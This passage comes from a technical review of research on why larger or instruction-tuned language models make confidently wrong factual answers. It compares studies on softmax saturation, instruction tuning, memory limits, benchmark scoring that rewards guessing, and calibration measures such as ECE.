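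They removed synonyms, small spelling differences and other doubtful cases to avoid counting answers that were wrong only by the grading rule. These cases made up 10% to 45% of the supposed errors, depending on the model.

Many of the confident errors recurred when the prompt changed. Of the TriviaQA questions on which Mistral-7B made a confident error under at least one of the two prompts, 28% led to one under both. The overlap was 5% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size. Confident errors therefore seem tied to particular questions, not just to random variation in the probabilities.

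Simhi and colleagues compared sizes only once, testing Gemma-2 base models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. The certainty of the errors was similar, and in some cases slightly higher in the larger model. Liang and colleagues would predict stronger growth, since under the cube-root rule tripling a model's size would be enough to raise C from 10% to 20%. But the comparison covers only errors on known facts, and may be weak evidence about facts the models never learned.

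In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), the probability of the wrong first token rose with size in instruction-tuned models but stayed near 0.30 in base models.

#### A threshold that moves with the model

In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer a "delusion" if the model's confidence in it exceeds its average confidence in right answers on the same dataset. Their token-based measure of confidence is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the reply. The table shows how their results change from the smaller to the larger model in each pair.

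| Models and benchmark | Error rate | Delusions among errors | Delusions among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to 72B, TriviaQA | 39.8% to 24.7% | 20.8% to 23.4% | 8.3% to 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B to 72B, Natural Questions | 61.8% to 49.2% | 27.6% to 31.7% | 17.1% to 15.6% |
| Llama 8B to 70B, TriviaQA | 28.8% to 17.4% | 25.5% to 32.2% | 7.3% to 5.6% |
| Llama 8B to 70B, Natural Questions | 45.3% to 39.1% | 28.7% to 38.2% | 13.0% to 14.9% |

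In all four comparisons, high-confidence errors made up a larger share of the larger model's errors. In three of the four, the larger model still made high-confidence errors on a smaller share of questions, because total errors fell faster than the confident share rose. These results extend the comparison well beyond 14 billion parameters. They are consistent with Liang and colleagues' finding that the confident share grows with model size, but give little support to their claim that confident errors also become more frequent.

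The rise was modest, between 2.6 and 9.5 percentage points for a roughly tenfold increase in size. C might have risen much more in the same models because it uses a fixed entropy threshold, whereas Xu and colleagues' threshold rises whenever a model becomes more confident in its right answers. If confidence rose equally for right and wrong answers, C would increase but the share of delusions could stay the same.

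The Llama comparison also mixes size with other changes, because the smaller model belongs to Llama 3.1 and the larger to Llama 3.3.

#### Agreement and stated confidence

Xu and colleagues applied other measures of confidence to the same wrong answers, and the effect of model size depended heavily on the measure. When they used agreement, the share of repeated answers that match the most common one, delusions rose from 20.1% to 53.2% of errors between the two Llama models on TriviaQA but fell from 31.5% to 21.7% between the two Qwen2.5 models on Natural Questions.

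They also asked each model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to the word "True". By this measure, the share of delusions rose in all four comparisons, for example from 48.6% to 71.9% for Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA.

A growing C doesn't imply that larger models state higher confidence when they are wrong. When Qwen2.5 gave a percentage confidence with each answer, delusions on TriviaQA fell from 77.8% of errors in the smaller model to 29.8% in the larger. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), by contrast, median stated confidence hardly changed with size and was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and task.

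### Lists and longer answers

Before anyone measured the confident share of wrong answers, researchers had noticed that larger models make different kinds of errors from smaller ones. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models for more facts than existed. One prompt began a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. Small models in the Pythia family tended to run out of answers and repeat themselves, while larger models gave more correct answers but also invented more false ones.

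When Ivgi and colleagues asked Pythia models about people and works that did not exist, invented answers rose from about 15% of the output in models with under 1 billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. None of these models declined to answer. Longer pretraining had a similar effect. The 6.9-billion-parameter model mostly repeated itself after 2 to 4 billion tokens of training, but it later repeated less and invented more.

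These results concern the type of output, not its probability. Readers can spot repetition more easily than a plausible invention, so the errors became harder to detect from the text alone. However, Ivgi and colleagues suggested in a footnote that uncertainty might not appear in the final logits, which determine the token probabilities, because once a model has fallen back on a certain behaviour, the next token may receive a very high logit.

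*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examines errors in long replies from 11 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Chakrabarti used Claude with web search to check individual claims and estimated how often they were unsupported at the start and end of a reply. Larger models started out more accurate, but their error rate rose proportionally more as the reply went on. The table shows this for Qwen3 models on LongFact++, a set of open-ended factual prompts. The last two columns are approximate because they combine figures from two statistical fits.

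| Model | Unsupported claims at start | Relative increase by end | Unsupported claims at end | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 14% | 72% | 9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% | 49% | 57% | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 87% | 49% | 23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 97% | 42% | 20 |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.7% | 82% | 34% | 15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 153% | 28% | 17 |

On these figures, larger models are more accurate at both the start and the end, although Chakrabarti concludes that they are less reliable. Their relative increase in error rate is larger mainly because they start from a lower rate. In percentage points, the increase is largest at 4 billion parameters and somewhat smaller above that size.

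Chakrabarti also measured semantic entropy, which bears more directly on confident errors. It is calculated by sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning, and it is low when the samples agree. On unsupported claims that began a run of errors, it averaged 0.365 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.255 in the 8-billion-parameter one. On the unsupported claims that followed, the averages were 0.264 and 0.167. Larger models were therefore more consistent in their unsupported claims on average, but these averages don't show what share of the claims had almost no uncertainty.

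Semantic entropy was also about 30% lower on the later claims in a run than on the first, and the later ones were nearly four times as common. Chakrabarti attributes this to the first false claim becoming part of the text that the model continues. Token entropy rose when the model began an unsupported claim and fell by half within one token, but the model's disagreement with a stronger model lasted several tokens longer. Short answers, such as those to TriviaQA questions, leave little room for one false claim to lead to others, so C may understate how many confident errors appear in longer replies.

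### Closed models

All of these comparisons of model size use models with downloadable weights, which let researchers calculate the full set of token probabilities. Xu and colleagues limited their main study to open models and noted that token logits can be hard to obtain from closed ones.

Researchers could measure C without access to every logit. Entropy can be below 0.1 nats only if the leading token has at least 98% of the probability, so researchers could identify most of the confident answers if an interface reported the probabilities of a few leading tokens. Without any probabilities, they could sample the same answer repeatedly. At the standard sampling setting, a token with 98% probability appears in all ten samples about 82% of the time, but a token with 90% probability also does so 35% of the time. Ten samples would therefore give only a rough estimate of C.

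## Could instruction tuning or limited memory explain the trend instead?

All twelve models in the main test were instruction-tuned. Liang and colleagues attribute the models' wide logit gaps to pretraining, but their test can't show which stage of training widened them. They list the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common part of instruction tuning, as an open question.

Two of Liang and colleagues' results suggest that instruction tuning is neither necessary nor sufficient for confident errors. C rose with width in the small networks that memorised codes, which had no instruction tuning, and the instruction-tuned SmolLM2 models made almost no confident errors. Measuring C in the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models would allow a direct comparison. Liang and colleagues did not do this, although the developers of all four families have published base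 versions.

### Near misses in base and instruction-tuned models

The closest substitute is *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, in which Yeom, Sok and colleagues tested nine base Qwen and Llama models and their nine instruction-tuned counterparts on 3,000 questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open. The models had 0.8 to 72 billion parameters.

For each reply, the researchers added up the probability of every first token that could begin an accepted answer. In one example, the answer was St Basil's Cathedral. The model gave 0.24 to "Saint", 0.12 to "St" and 0.13 to "C", about half of the probability in total. It still began its reply with "Mos", the start of "Moscow", because that was the most probable single token, at 0.31.

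Yeom and colleagues call a wrong answer a commitment failure when the tokens that could begin an accepted answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2. In about a fifth of these cases, the model chose a first token that could not begin an accepted answer, as with "Mos". They call these selection failures. In the rest, the first token fitted but the reply went wrong later, as when the model answered "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The table compares the smallest and largest models, and its last column covers selection failures only.

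| Models | Commitment failures among errors | Number of selection failures | Mean probability of the wrong first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen instruction-tuned, 0.8B to 72B | 16% to 41% | 81 to 114 | 0.31 to 0.57 |
| Qwen base, 0.8B to 72B | 15% to 42% | 62 to 119 | 0.27 to 0.31 |
| Llama instruction-tuned, 1B to 70B | 16% to 47% | 84 to 170 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| Llama base, 1B to 70B | 18% to 40% | 44 to 210 | 0.26 to 0.33 |

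In the instruction-tuned models, the probability of the wrong token rises with each increase in model size. In the base models it stays near 0.30, and Yeom and colleagues conclude that greater size makes models more confident in wrong tokens only in combination with instruction tuning. The Llama base models are a slight exception, since their probability rises by 0.07, compared with 0.16 after tuning.

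The share of commitment failures rises about as much in the base models as in the instruction-tuned ones, so the rise doesn't depend on instruction tuning. We would expect this rise if larger models know more. A larger model gives the right answer some probability on more questions, so fewer of its errors come from questions where the right answer had almost no probability. In the instruction-tuned Llama models, errors of that kind fell from 2,158 in the smallest model to 879 in the largest, while commitment failures rose from 401 to 780.

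Most of the wrong token's extra probability after instruction tuning seems to come from tokens other than the right answer, which would include other ways of opening a reply. The wrong token was typically 1.11 times as probable as the right answer in the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, and 1.65 times in the tuned version. If those two tokens had been the only options, the wrong token's probability would have risen from 0.53 to 0.62, much less than its actual rise from 0.31 to 0.57.

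#### Weak points in the comparison

The Llama models give a cleaner comparison than the Qwen models, which differ in generation as well as size. The Qwen models with up to 9 billion parameters are from Qwen3.5 and the largest from the older Qwen2.5. Yeom and colleagues also report running the Qwen3.5 models with weights compressed to 4 bits, which can alter token probabilities, although one of their appendices gives 16 bits.

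Some Qwen3.5 base models hardly answered the questions. Those with 2 and 4 billion parameters assigned 93% to 99% of the probability at the first position to a blank line. The four Qwen3.5 base models got only 1% to 3% of the questions right, and three of them produced fewer than 35 selection failures each. The Llama base models were nearly as accurate as their tuned versions, so filler such as blank lines was probably a smaller problem for them.

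The grading also looks too strict. The tuned Qwen2.5-72B got 36% of the questions right in this study, whereas Xu and colleagues measured 51% for Qwen2.5-72B on Natural Questions alone, the harder of the two datasets. A right answer that the grader marked wrong would look like a commitment failure, because the model would have put high probability on an accepted first token. As with C, some of the rise to 47% may therefore come from the grader. Selection failures are less likely to be grading errors, since their first token matched no accepted spelling.

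### How much of the saturation account survives?

None of the selection failures can be a confident error in the sense that Liang and colleagues use, if entropy is taken at the first token. The right answer has at least 0.2 of the probability, which leaves at most 0.8 for the wrong token. The lowest possible entropy is therefore

$$-0.8 \ln 0.8 - 0.2 \ln 0.2 = 0.50 \text{ nats}$$

This is five times the 0.1 threshold. Selection failures are also rare, making up 3% to 10% of the tuned models' errors. Yeom and colleagues found that instruction tuning sharpens near misses, but C counts errors where the right answer had almost no chance, so base models could have many of those or very few.

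The result counts against the simplest version of the saturation account. If pretraining widened the gap on every question as models grew, near misses in base models should have become sharper too, but they barely did. The 0.2 requirement can't explain this, because the tuned models became much sharper under the same requirement. In the two Gemma-2 models that Simhi and colleagues compared, which were also base models, the certainty of errors hardly changed with size.

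The result is different at the second token of the reply. Yeom and colleagues looked separately at wrong replies whose first two tokens matched the start of an accepted answer. Mean entropy at the second token fell from 1.82 in the smallest Llama base model to 0.67 in the largest, and from 0.61 to 0.10 in the tuned models. Larger base models therefore do become more certain partway through a name, even without instruction tuning.

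However, this group is particularly likely to include right answers that were marked wrong. The paper's example is a reply of "George Washington Carver" when the correct answer is George Washington. But under the paper's stated rule, a reply passes if it contains an accepted answer, so this one would have been marked correct.

Pretraining and instruction tuning could also reinforce each other. Suppose a base model has a mean gap of 1.5 on its wrong answers and tuning doubles every logit, raising the gap to 3. With a cutoff of 5, the law for C gives 3.6% before tuning and 19% after. In this example, modest growth in the base models' gaps would be hard to see in their own C but obvious in the tuned versions. Differences in tuning could also plausibly explain why C on TriviaQA ranged from 2.5% to 20.2% among three models with about 7 billion parameters.

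### Calibration before and after post-training

The idea that post-training makes a model overconfident is older than either paper. OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, showed worse calibration after reinforcement learning. The charts compare two stages of one model, so they are evidence about the effect of post-training, not about the effect of model size.

Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. Take all the answers to which a model gives a probability above some threshold. Let m be the total probability the model puts on them, and f the share of the training text that consists of such answers. Now multiply all their probabilities by a factor s and rescale everything so that the total is one again. Up to a constant, the average loss is

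$$L(s) = -f \ln s + \ln(s\,m + 1 - m)$$

The slope of the loss at s = 1 is m − f, so lowering these probabilities reduces the loss when m is above f, and raising them does when m is below f. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore finish pretraining with m close to f. Reinforcement learning optimises a reward instead of this loss, so nothing in it keeps m close to f.

This property is weaker than full calibration because it concerns one threshold and an average over the training text. A model could have it and still be overconfident about obscure trivia.

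Newer data from Yeom and colleagues agree with OpenAI's finding, though the size of the difference varies. In all five pairs where the base and tuned models were roughly equally accurate, the base model's token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better. After tuning, the AUROC fell from 0.812 to 0.740 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.776 to 0.705 for Qwen2.5-72B, but only from 0.781 to 0.776 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

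Yeom and colleagues also compared accuracy with the total probability of the accepted first tokens. The expected calibration error (ECE) of this score was 0.046 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama base model and 0.080 for the tuned version. A user could not see this score as a measure of confidence, because calculating it requires the answer key.

If a model were perfectly calibrated on a benchmark, at most about 2% of its confident answers would be wrong, because entropy below 0.1 nats requires a top probability of at least 0.98. U, the share of all questions with a confident wrong answer, would also be at most about 2%. For the tuned Qwen2.5-14B, U was 7% on TriviaQA and 18% on NQ-Open. Measuring U in the base version would show whether the excess existed before instruction tuning. The 2% limit treats the first token as the whole answer, so a fair test would need answers that can be identified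 from their first token.

### A model with too little memory for every fact

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) explains confident errors without referring to logits. It starts from a huge set of plausible claims, such as every pairing of a person with a date of birth, of which a tiny, random fraction are facts. For each claim, the model outputs a probability that it is one of the facts the model was trained on. Log loss penalises low confidence in facts and high confidence in other claims. The model's weights can store only a limited number of bits about which claims are facts.

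One might expect a model that is short of memory to forget some facts or to be unsure about many. Guo and Li prove that a different strategy is best. When facts are very rare among the claims, the most efficient model gives every fact the same high confidence. It gives exactly that confidence to a fraction q of the non-facts as well, and zero to the rest. The memory this requires is

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{q} \text{ bits per fact}$$

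The formula can be explained with an endless numbered list of random rules, each of which accepts a fraction q of all claims. Any one rule accepts all n facts with probability qⁿ, so finding one that does takes about (1/q)ⁿ tries. The model only has to store that rule's number, which takes about n log₂(1/q) bits.

If the model gave a doubtful score such as 0.3 only to non-facts, it could lower its loss by changing that score to zero, without using any more memory. So the only non-facts that should keep some confidence are those the model cannot tell apart from facts.

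The model gives the same confidence to facts and to the non-facts it wrongly accepts, and that confidence depends on how training weights the two. With equal weights, minimising the loss gives a confidence of 1/(1 + q), where q is the fraction of non-facts the model accepts. This equals the share of facts among all the claims it accepts. With 2 bits of memory per fact, q is 1/4 and the confidence is 0.8. With 10 bits, q is about 1/1,000 and the confidence is 0.999. A model with more memory therefore accepts non-facts less often, but with more confidence.

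Any threshold on this confidence that removes the false acceptances also removes the facts. Guo and Li also analyse models that only accept or reject each claim. If such a model never accepts a non-fact, the memory it needs per fact grows without limit as the number of possible claims grows, unless it rejects everything.

#### What the experiments found

Guo and Li trained small transformers, with 8,767 to 33,085 parameters, to recognise 15,145 random 15-letter strings as facts. Most other strings got a confidence near zero, but some scored in the same high range as the facts. The networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. The middle-sized network had one parameter per fact, so its memory could reduce q only to about a quarter.

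The networks matched the theorem well but not exactly. They used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the losses they achieved, as measured by how far apart the scores on facts and non-facts were. The scores spread out instead of gathering at one value when training put little weight on facts. Increasing that weight made the networks recognise more facts but also accept many more false strings.

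A second experiment used LoRA adapters to teach Qwen3.5-2B 10,000 facts, either random 13-digit numbers or real book identifiers (ISBNs). All twelve runs came within 14% to 22% of the minimum. The model's earlier training on ordinary text helped it learn the facts faster but didn't noticeably improve the final trade-off. The adapters stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trained parameter, so a parameter count can greatly overstate the memory available for facts.

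In both experiments, training included labelled examples of non-facts. Ordinary pretraining has no such labels, and most of a language model's parameters are used for other tasks. The experiments therefore support the theorem better than they support its application to chatbots.

#### From claims to answers

The theorem concerns the probability that a claim is true, while C depends on the probabilities of next tokens. The birthday example can connect the two, with some added assumptions that Guo and Li do not make. Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a person the model has never encountered. The model checks all 365 dates, divides its probability evenly among those it accepts, and declines to answer if it accepts none. An answer is confident if exactly one date was accepted. The number of accepted dates then follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 365q, which gives these results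 for unknown people:

| Memory per fact | At least one date accepted (errors) | Exactly one accepted (confident errors) | Confident share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 100% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 7 bits | 94% | 16% | 17% |
| 10 bits | 30% | 25% | 83% |
| 13 bits | 4.4% | 4.3% | 98% |

The three columns of results correspond to E, U and C. As memory grows, E falls and C rises, while U first rises and then falls. E and C changed in the same directions in the main test, but this example doesn't need longer training to widen logit gaps. With little memory, the model accepts many dates and is uncertain which to choose, while with more memory it usually accepts none. When the model with more memory does make a mistake, it has seldom accepted a second date that would make it less certain.

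The example is far too simple to predict C for a real model. Language models don't check every date or reliably decline to answer, and nobody has measured how many bits they use to store each fact. But the example fits the Qwen2.5 family better than an explanation based on training time does. Qwen2.5's developers apparently trained all sizes on similar amounts of text, so the larger models had more parameters for the same facts.

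### Unavoidable errors and scoring that rewards guesses

Kalai and colleagues argue that a calibrated base model must make some errors even if it has plenty of memory and perfectly accurate training text. Their argument relies on singletons, which are facts that appear exactly once in the training text. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the text are singletons. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing then implies that about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays were not in the text. A model that imitates the text will state birthdays for such people about as often as the source does, and almost all of those birthdays will be wrong.

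For arbitrary facts with w possible wrong answers each and N training examples, they prove that, with at least 99% probability,

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; \text{singleton share} - \frac{2}{w} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - |m - f|$$

The last term is the calibration error from the previous argument, measured at a threshold of 1/w. With 364 wrong dates, 100 million examples, 20% singletons and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 18%. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors but no longer match the text, so m and f would be far apart.

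Unavoidable errors need not be confident, because pretraining penalises a confident guess at an unknown birthday more than an even spread over the dates. This part of the argument therefore explains why E doesn't reach zero, but it doesn't explain C. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version in *Nature* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), makes the same distinction between one-off details, which lead to unavoidable errors, and recurring regularities such as grammar, which do not.

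Kalai and colleagues argue that errors survive post-training because of how developers test models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore always scores higher on average than declining to answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, for example, earns an average of 0.1 points, while declining earns zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one might give some.

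They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. They want the rule added to the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would carry little weight against many tests that reward guessing.

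If developers also train models on such scores, rewarding accuracy could push the output probabilities towards zero entropy. Suppose the evidence available to a model makes Koror 60% likely to be the capital of Palau and Ngerulmud 40%. The model minimises log loss by giving them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If it samples its answers in those proportions, it is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time on questions like this, compared with 60% if it always says Koror. Rewarding right answers favours putting all the probability on Koror. Kalai and colleagues don't make this calculation, but the effect would explain both GPT-4's loss of calibration and sharper wrong tokens after tuning.

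The proposed penalty would not remove this pressure. With a target of 50%, the model should still answer, and always saying Koror would still score best. The penalty would reduce poorly supported answers, but the remaining errors could have entropy as low as before.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

Saturation and limited memory make opposite predictions about longer pretraining. If saturation explains the trend, C should keep rising across successive checkpoints of one base model. If limited memory explains it, C should fall when the weights are already full and the new text contains new facts, because each fact gets fewer bits. Comparing base and tuned models of several sizes would test the role of instruction tuning. The predictions below extend each argument to C, which only Liang and colleagues measured.

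| Explanation | Base models | Longer pretraining at the same size | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax saturation | C rises with size even without tuning | C rises as logit gaps widen | C rises if larger models also train for longer |
| Instruction tuning | C stays low and changes little with size | Little change in C | C rises mainly in tuned models |
| Limited memory | Confident errors occur without tuning, and C rises with size | E rises and C falls once memory is full and new facts keep arriving | E falls and C rises as memory per fact grows |
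| Unavoidable errors and accuracy scoring | Errors on one-off facts, but U of at most about 2% if calibrated | E falls if the added text repeats rare facts | Errors on one-off facts remain, and C depends on post-training |

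## Does a larger confident share mean worse calibration?

Liang and colleagues write that saturation worsens "entropy-based calibration" as models grow, but they report no calibration error for any model. They measured C, which can rise while calibration stays perfect. Three quantities are easy to confuse here:

- C is the share of wrong answers that are confident.
- F is the share of confident answers that are wrong.
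- ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over all answers, confident or not.

F and ECE test whether a model's confidence is justified. C on its own does not.

### C in a perfectly calibrated model

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions, and their confidence always equals their chance of being right. The small model has a confidence of 0.98 on 100 questions and 0.30 on the other 900. The large model has a confidence of 0.98 on 600 and 0.50 on the other 400. A top probability of 0.98 just qualifies as confident if one other token has the remaining 0.02, because the entropy is then 0.098 nats.

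| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers at 0.98 | 2 | 12 |
| Wrong answers at lower confidence | 630 | 200 |
| Error rate E | 63.2% | 21.2% |
| C | 0.3% | 5.7% |
| F | 2% | 2% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |

C is 18 times as high in the large model, although both models are perfectly calibrated. If K is the share of all answers that are confident, then

$$C = \frac{K\,F}{E}$$

From the small model to the large one, K rises sixfold and E falls to a third, while F stays the same. A model that simply knows more will therefore tend to have a higher C.

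When calibrated models improve with size, their mean entropy must fall along with their loss. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) shows that a fully calibrated model's mean entropy equals its mean loss. Entropy is the average loss a model would have if its own probabilities were correct, and in a calibrated model they are correct on average.

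A well-calibrated model may also know very little. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a model that ignores the context and always gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the text, which makes it perfectly calibrated but almost useless.

### Too many confident answers are wrong

Calibration does limit U, the share of all questions that draw a confident wrong answer. As explained earlier, perfect calibration would keep both F and U below about 2%, or about 1.3% if the entropy threshold is in bits. In Liang and colleagues' main test, U exceeded 2% for five of the twelve models on TriviaQA and for six on NQ-Open, where Qwen2.5-14B had the highest U, at about 18%.

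The published figures don't include the number of confident right answers, so we can only calculate a minimum for F, by assuming that every right answer was confident. The table shows this minimum for Qwen2.5 on NQ-Open.

| Model | Confident errors | Right answers | Lowest possible F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 135 | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12 | 259 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 143 | 292 | 33% |
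| Qwen2.5-7B | 146 | 404 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 268 | 511 | 34% |

At least a third of the largest model's confident answers were wrong, compared with 2% for a calibrated model. On TriviaQA, where the same model is more accurate, at least 9% were wrong.

F may not rise with model size, even though its minimum does. A small model is probably confident in few of its right answers, so its true F could be far above the minimum. If Qwen2.5-0.5B was confident in only four right answers, its one confident error would make F 20%.

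The same counts put a floor under ECE. Suppose we sort answers into ten equal bins by the probability of the first token. The 268 confident errors of Qwen2.5-14B are all in the top bin, where each adds at least 0.98 to the excess of confidence over accuracy. Each right answer in that bin can offset at most 0.1. The ECE is therefore at least

$$\frac{268 \times 0.98 - 511 \times 0.1}{1500} = 0.14$$

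or 14 percentage points. But Qwen2.5-0.5B could easily have been as badly calibrated. It got 9% of the questions right, so an average confidence of 23% would give it the same ECE. Its overconfidence would mostly have been at moderate probabilities, which C ignores.

### The first token is not the whole answer

These calculations assume that Liang and colleagues measured entropy at the first token, and that this token's probability is the chance that the whole answer is true. Suppose the right answer is John Adams, and a model gives a probability of 0.99 to "John", then 0.4 to "Adams", 0.3 to "Jay" and 0.3 to "Hancock". The full name has a probability of about 0.40. Both token distributions could be perfectly calibrated, yet the answer would be wrong about 60% of the time with almost no entropy at the first token. A predictable opening phrase can also make first-token entropy low when the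 answer itself is uncertain.

Qwen2.5-14B gave at most 779 confident answers on NQ-Open, of which 268 were wrong and up to 511 were right. If its first-token probabilities were calibrated, at most 2% of those answers, or about 16, could have started with a token that no right answer starts with. The other 252 confident errors (94%) would have to start like a right answer and go wrong later, or be right answers that the grader rejected.

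That seems like a lot. In the largest tuned Llama model that Yeom and colleagues tested, only about 37% of errors were near misses that began with an acceptable token and went wrong later. Their figure covers errors at every level of confidence, so the share among confident errors could be higher, and a fixed opening phrase could raise it further. Without the replies, we can't tell how much of the excess comes from real overconfidence about facts.

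### From image classifiers to multiple choice

The idea that larger networks are less well calibrated comes from image classification. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that calibration got worse even as classification errors became rarer, and that larger networks tended to be worse calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) re-examined the question, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that image classifiers can be well calibrated too.

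Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference between networks to when training stops. Developers of image classifiers care most about the number of errors, so they often keep training after the loss on new images has started to rise. This fits the earlier argument about logit gaps. Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, wider gaps still lower the training loss, but they increase the loss from each error on a new image. Developers of language models watch the loss on new text and stop before it rises, which limits overconfidence.

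According to Nakkiran and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and two later groups found that base language models can become better calibrated on multiple-choice questions as they get larger. These questions also avoid the first-token problem, because the whole answer is a single letter.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) is a newer comparison that includes tuned models. It tested two sizes from each of three model families on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and took confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters. The tuned models used their normal chat format. ECE is in percentage points.

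| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | Accuracy, tuned | ECE if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 16.7 | 69.1% | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 10.9 | 79.3% | 20.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.2 | 73.0% | 27.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 13.7 | 83.2% | 16.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 42.1 | 58.1% | 41.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 24.5 | 74.5% | 25.5 |

The larger tuned model has a lower ECE in every family. Among the base models, ECE falls slightly with size in two families and rises in Gemma 3.

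The last column, the error rate (100% minus accuracy), helps explain the improvement in tuned models. A model that is certain of every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate, so the ceiling on an overconfident model's ECE falls as accuracy rises. This ceiling assumes that only the chosen option is scored, which fits the paper's figures, although the paper describes scoring all four options. Llama's ECE is slightly over half the ceiling at both sizes. Gemma 3's is at or very near the ceiling at both sizes, so the models must have been almost certain of nearly every answer, right or wrong. Gemma 3's ECE fell from 42 to 25 points because the larger model made fewer errors, and C was probably very high in both models.

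A lower ECE is therefore compatible with an entropy alarm that misses most of the errors.

### Base models on ordinary text

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured calibration on 96 web texts from 2026, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. At roughly 90,000 positions per model, they compared the top token's probability with how often that token came next.

C grew most clearly in the Qwen2.5 family, whose base models had an ECE of 1.33 percentage points at 0.5 billion parameters, 0.64 at 14 billion and 0.57 at 72 billion. The first drop is clearly larger than the sampling error, but the second is within it. In Qwen3, ECE fell by 0.25 points between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, which could also be chance. All ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, had an ECE between 0.44 and 1.64 points.

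They also tested whether a simple two-parameter correction to the top token's probability could improve the predictions, fitting it on half the texts and scoring it on the other half. Because the correction uses only the model's own probabilities, it can lower the loss only if they were miscalibrated. In Qwen2.5, the gain shrank from 0.022% of the loss in the smallest model to 0.001% in the largest. In Pythia, the gain grew with model size above 160 million parameters, but even the biggest gain, in the largest model, was only 0.044%.

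These results count against the idea that pretraining makes large models overconfident in general. They are weaker evidence about calibration on facts, because most tokens in a text are not answers to factual questions. If 1% of tokens began an obscure fact and the model was overconfident by 30 points on all of them, they would add at most 0.3 points to the overall ECE. A model could therefore be seriously overconfident about rare facts and still have excellent average calibration.

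### Confidence in the meaning of an answer

Nakkiran and colleagues tested factual answers directly, with a measure that doesn't depend on wording. For each question, they sampled 50 replies and had another language model extract the answers and group those with the same meaning. Confidence was the share of replies in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 replies named Paris, in any wording, confidence was 70%. They call a model semantically calibrated if answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at other levels.

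The more than 650 experiments covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of the four datasets contained factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA) and two contained maths problems. Nearly all base models, including those with under 1 billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered with a short phrase or a sentence. More accurate models were no better or worse calibrated than less accurate ones.

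Their explanation builds on work by Błasiok and colleagues, which connects calibration with whether a simple change to a model's output could still lower its loss. The reasoning is similar to Kalai and colleagues' argument about pretraining, but it applies to the meaning of an answer. If a model gives each of its most likely answers a probability of 70%, summed over every wording, but those answers are right only 60% of the time, lowering the probability of all those wordings reduces the loss.

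Training can find this improvement only if the model can estimate its distribution over answers before it writes the first token. This is often possible for a question about a capital city, but much harder for a maths problem that takes many steps. As the theory suggests, base models were poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step. They were underconfident, because the most common final answer was usually right even when it appeared in only a modest share of the replies.

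The TriviaQA results are directly relevant to C. If base models are calibrated at every size, C computed from this kind of confidence should rise with accuracy for the same harmless reason as in the worked example. Tuned models were often overconfident, which fits the other evidence on post-training. Among the overconfident models, those with higher accuracy had lower calibration errors mainly because higher accuracy left less room for overconfidence, much as on MMLU.

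### Long texts have the opposite problem

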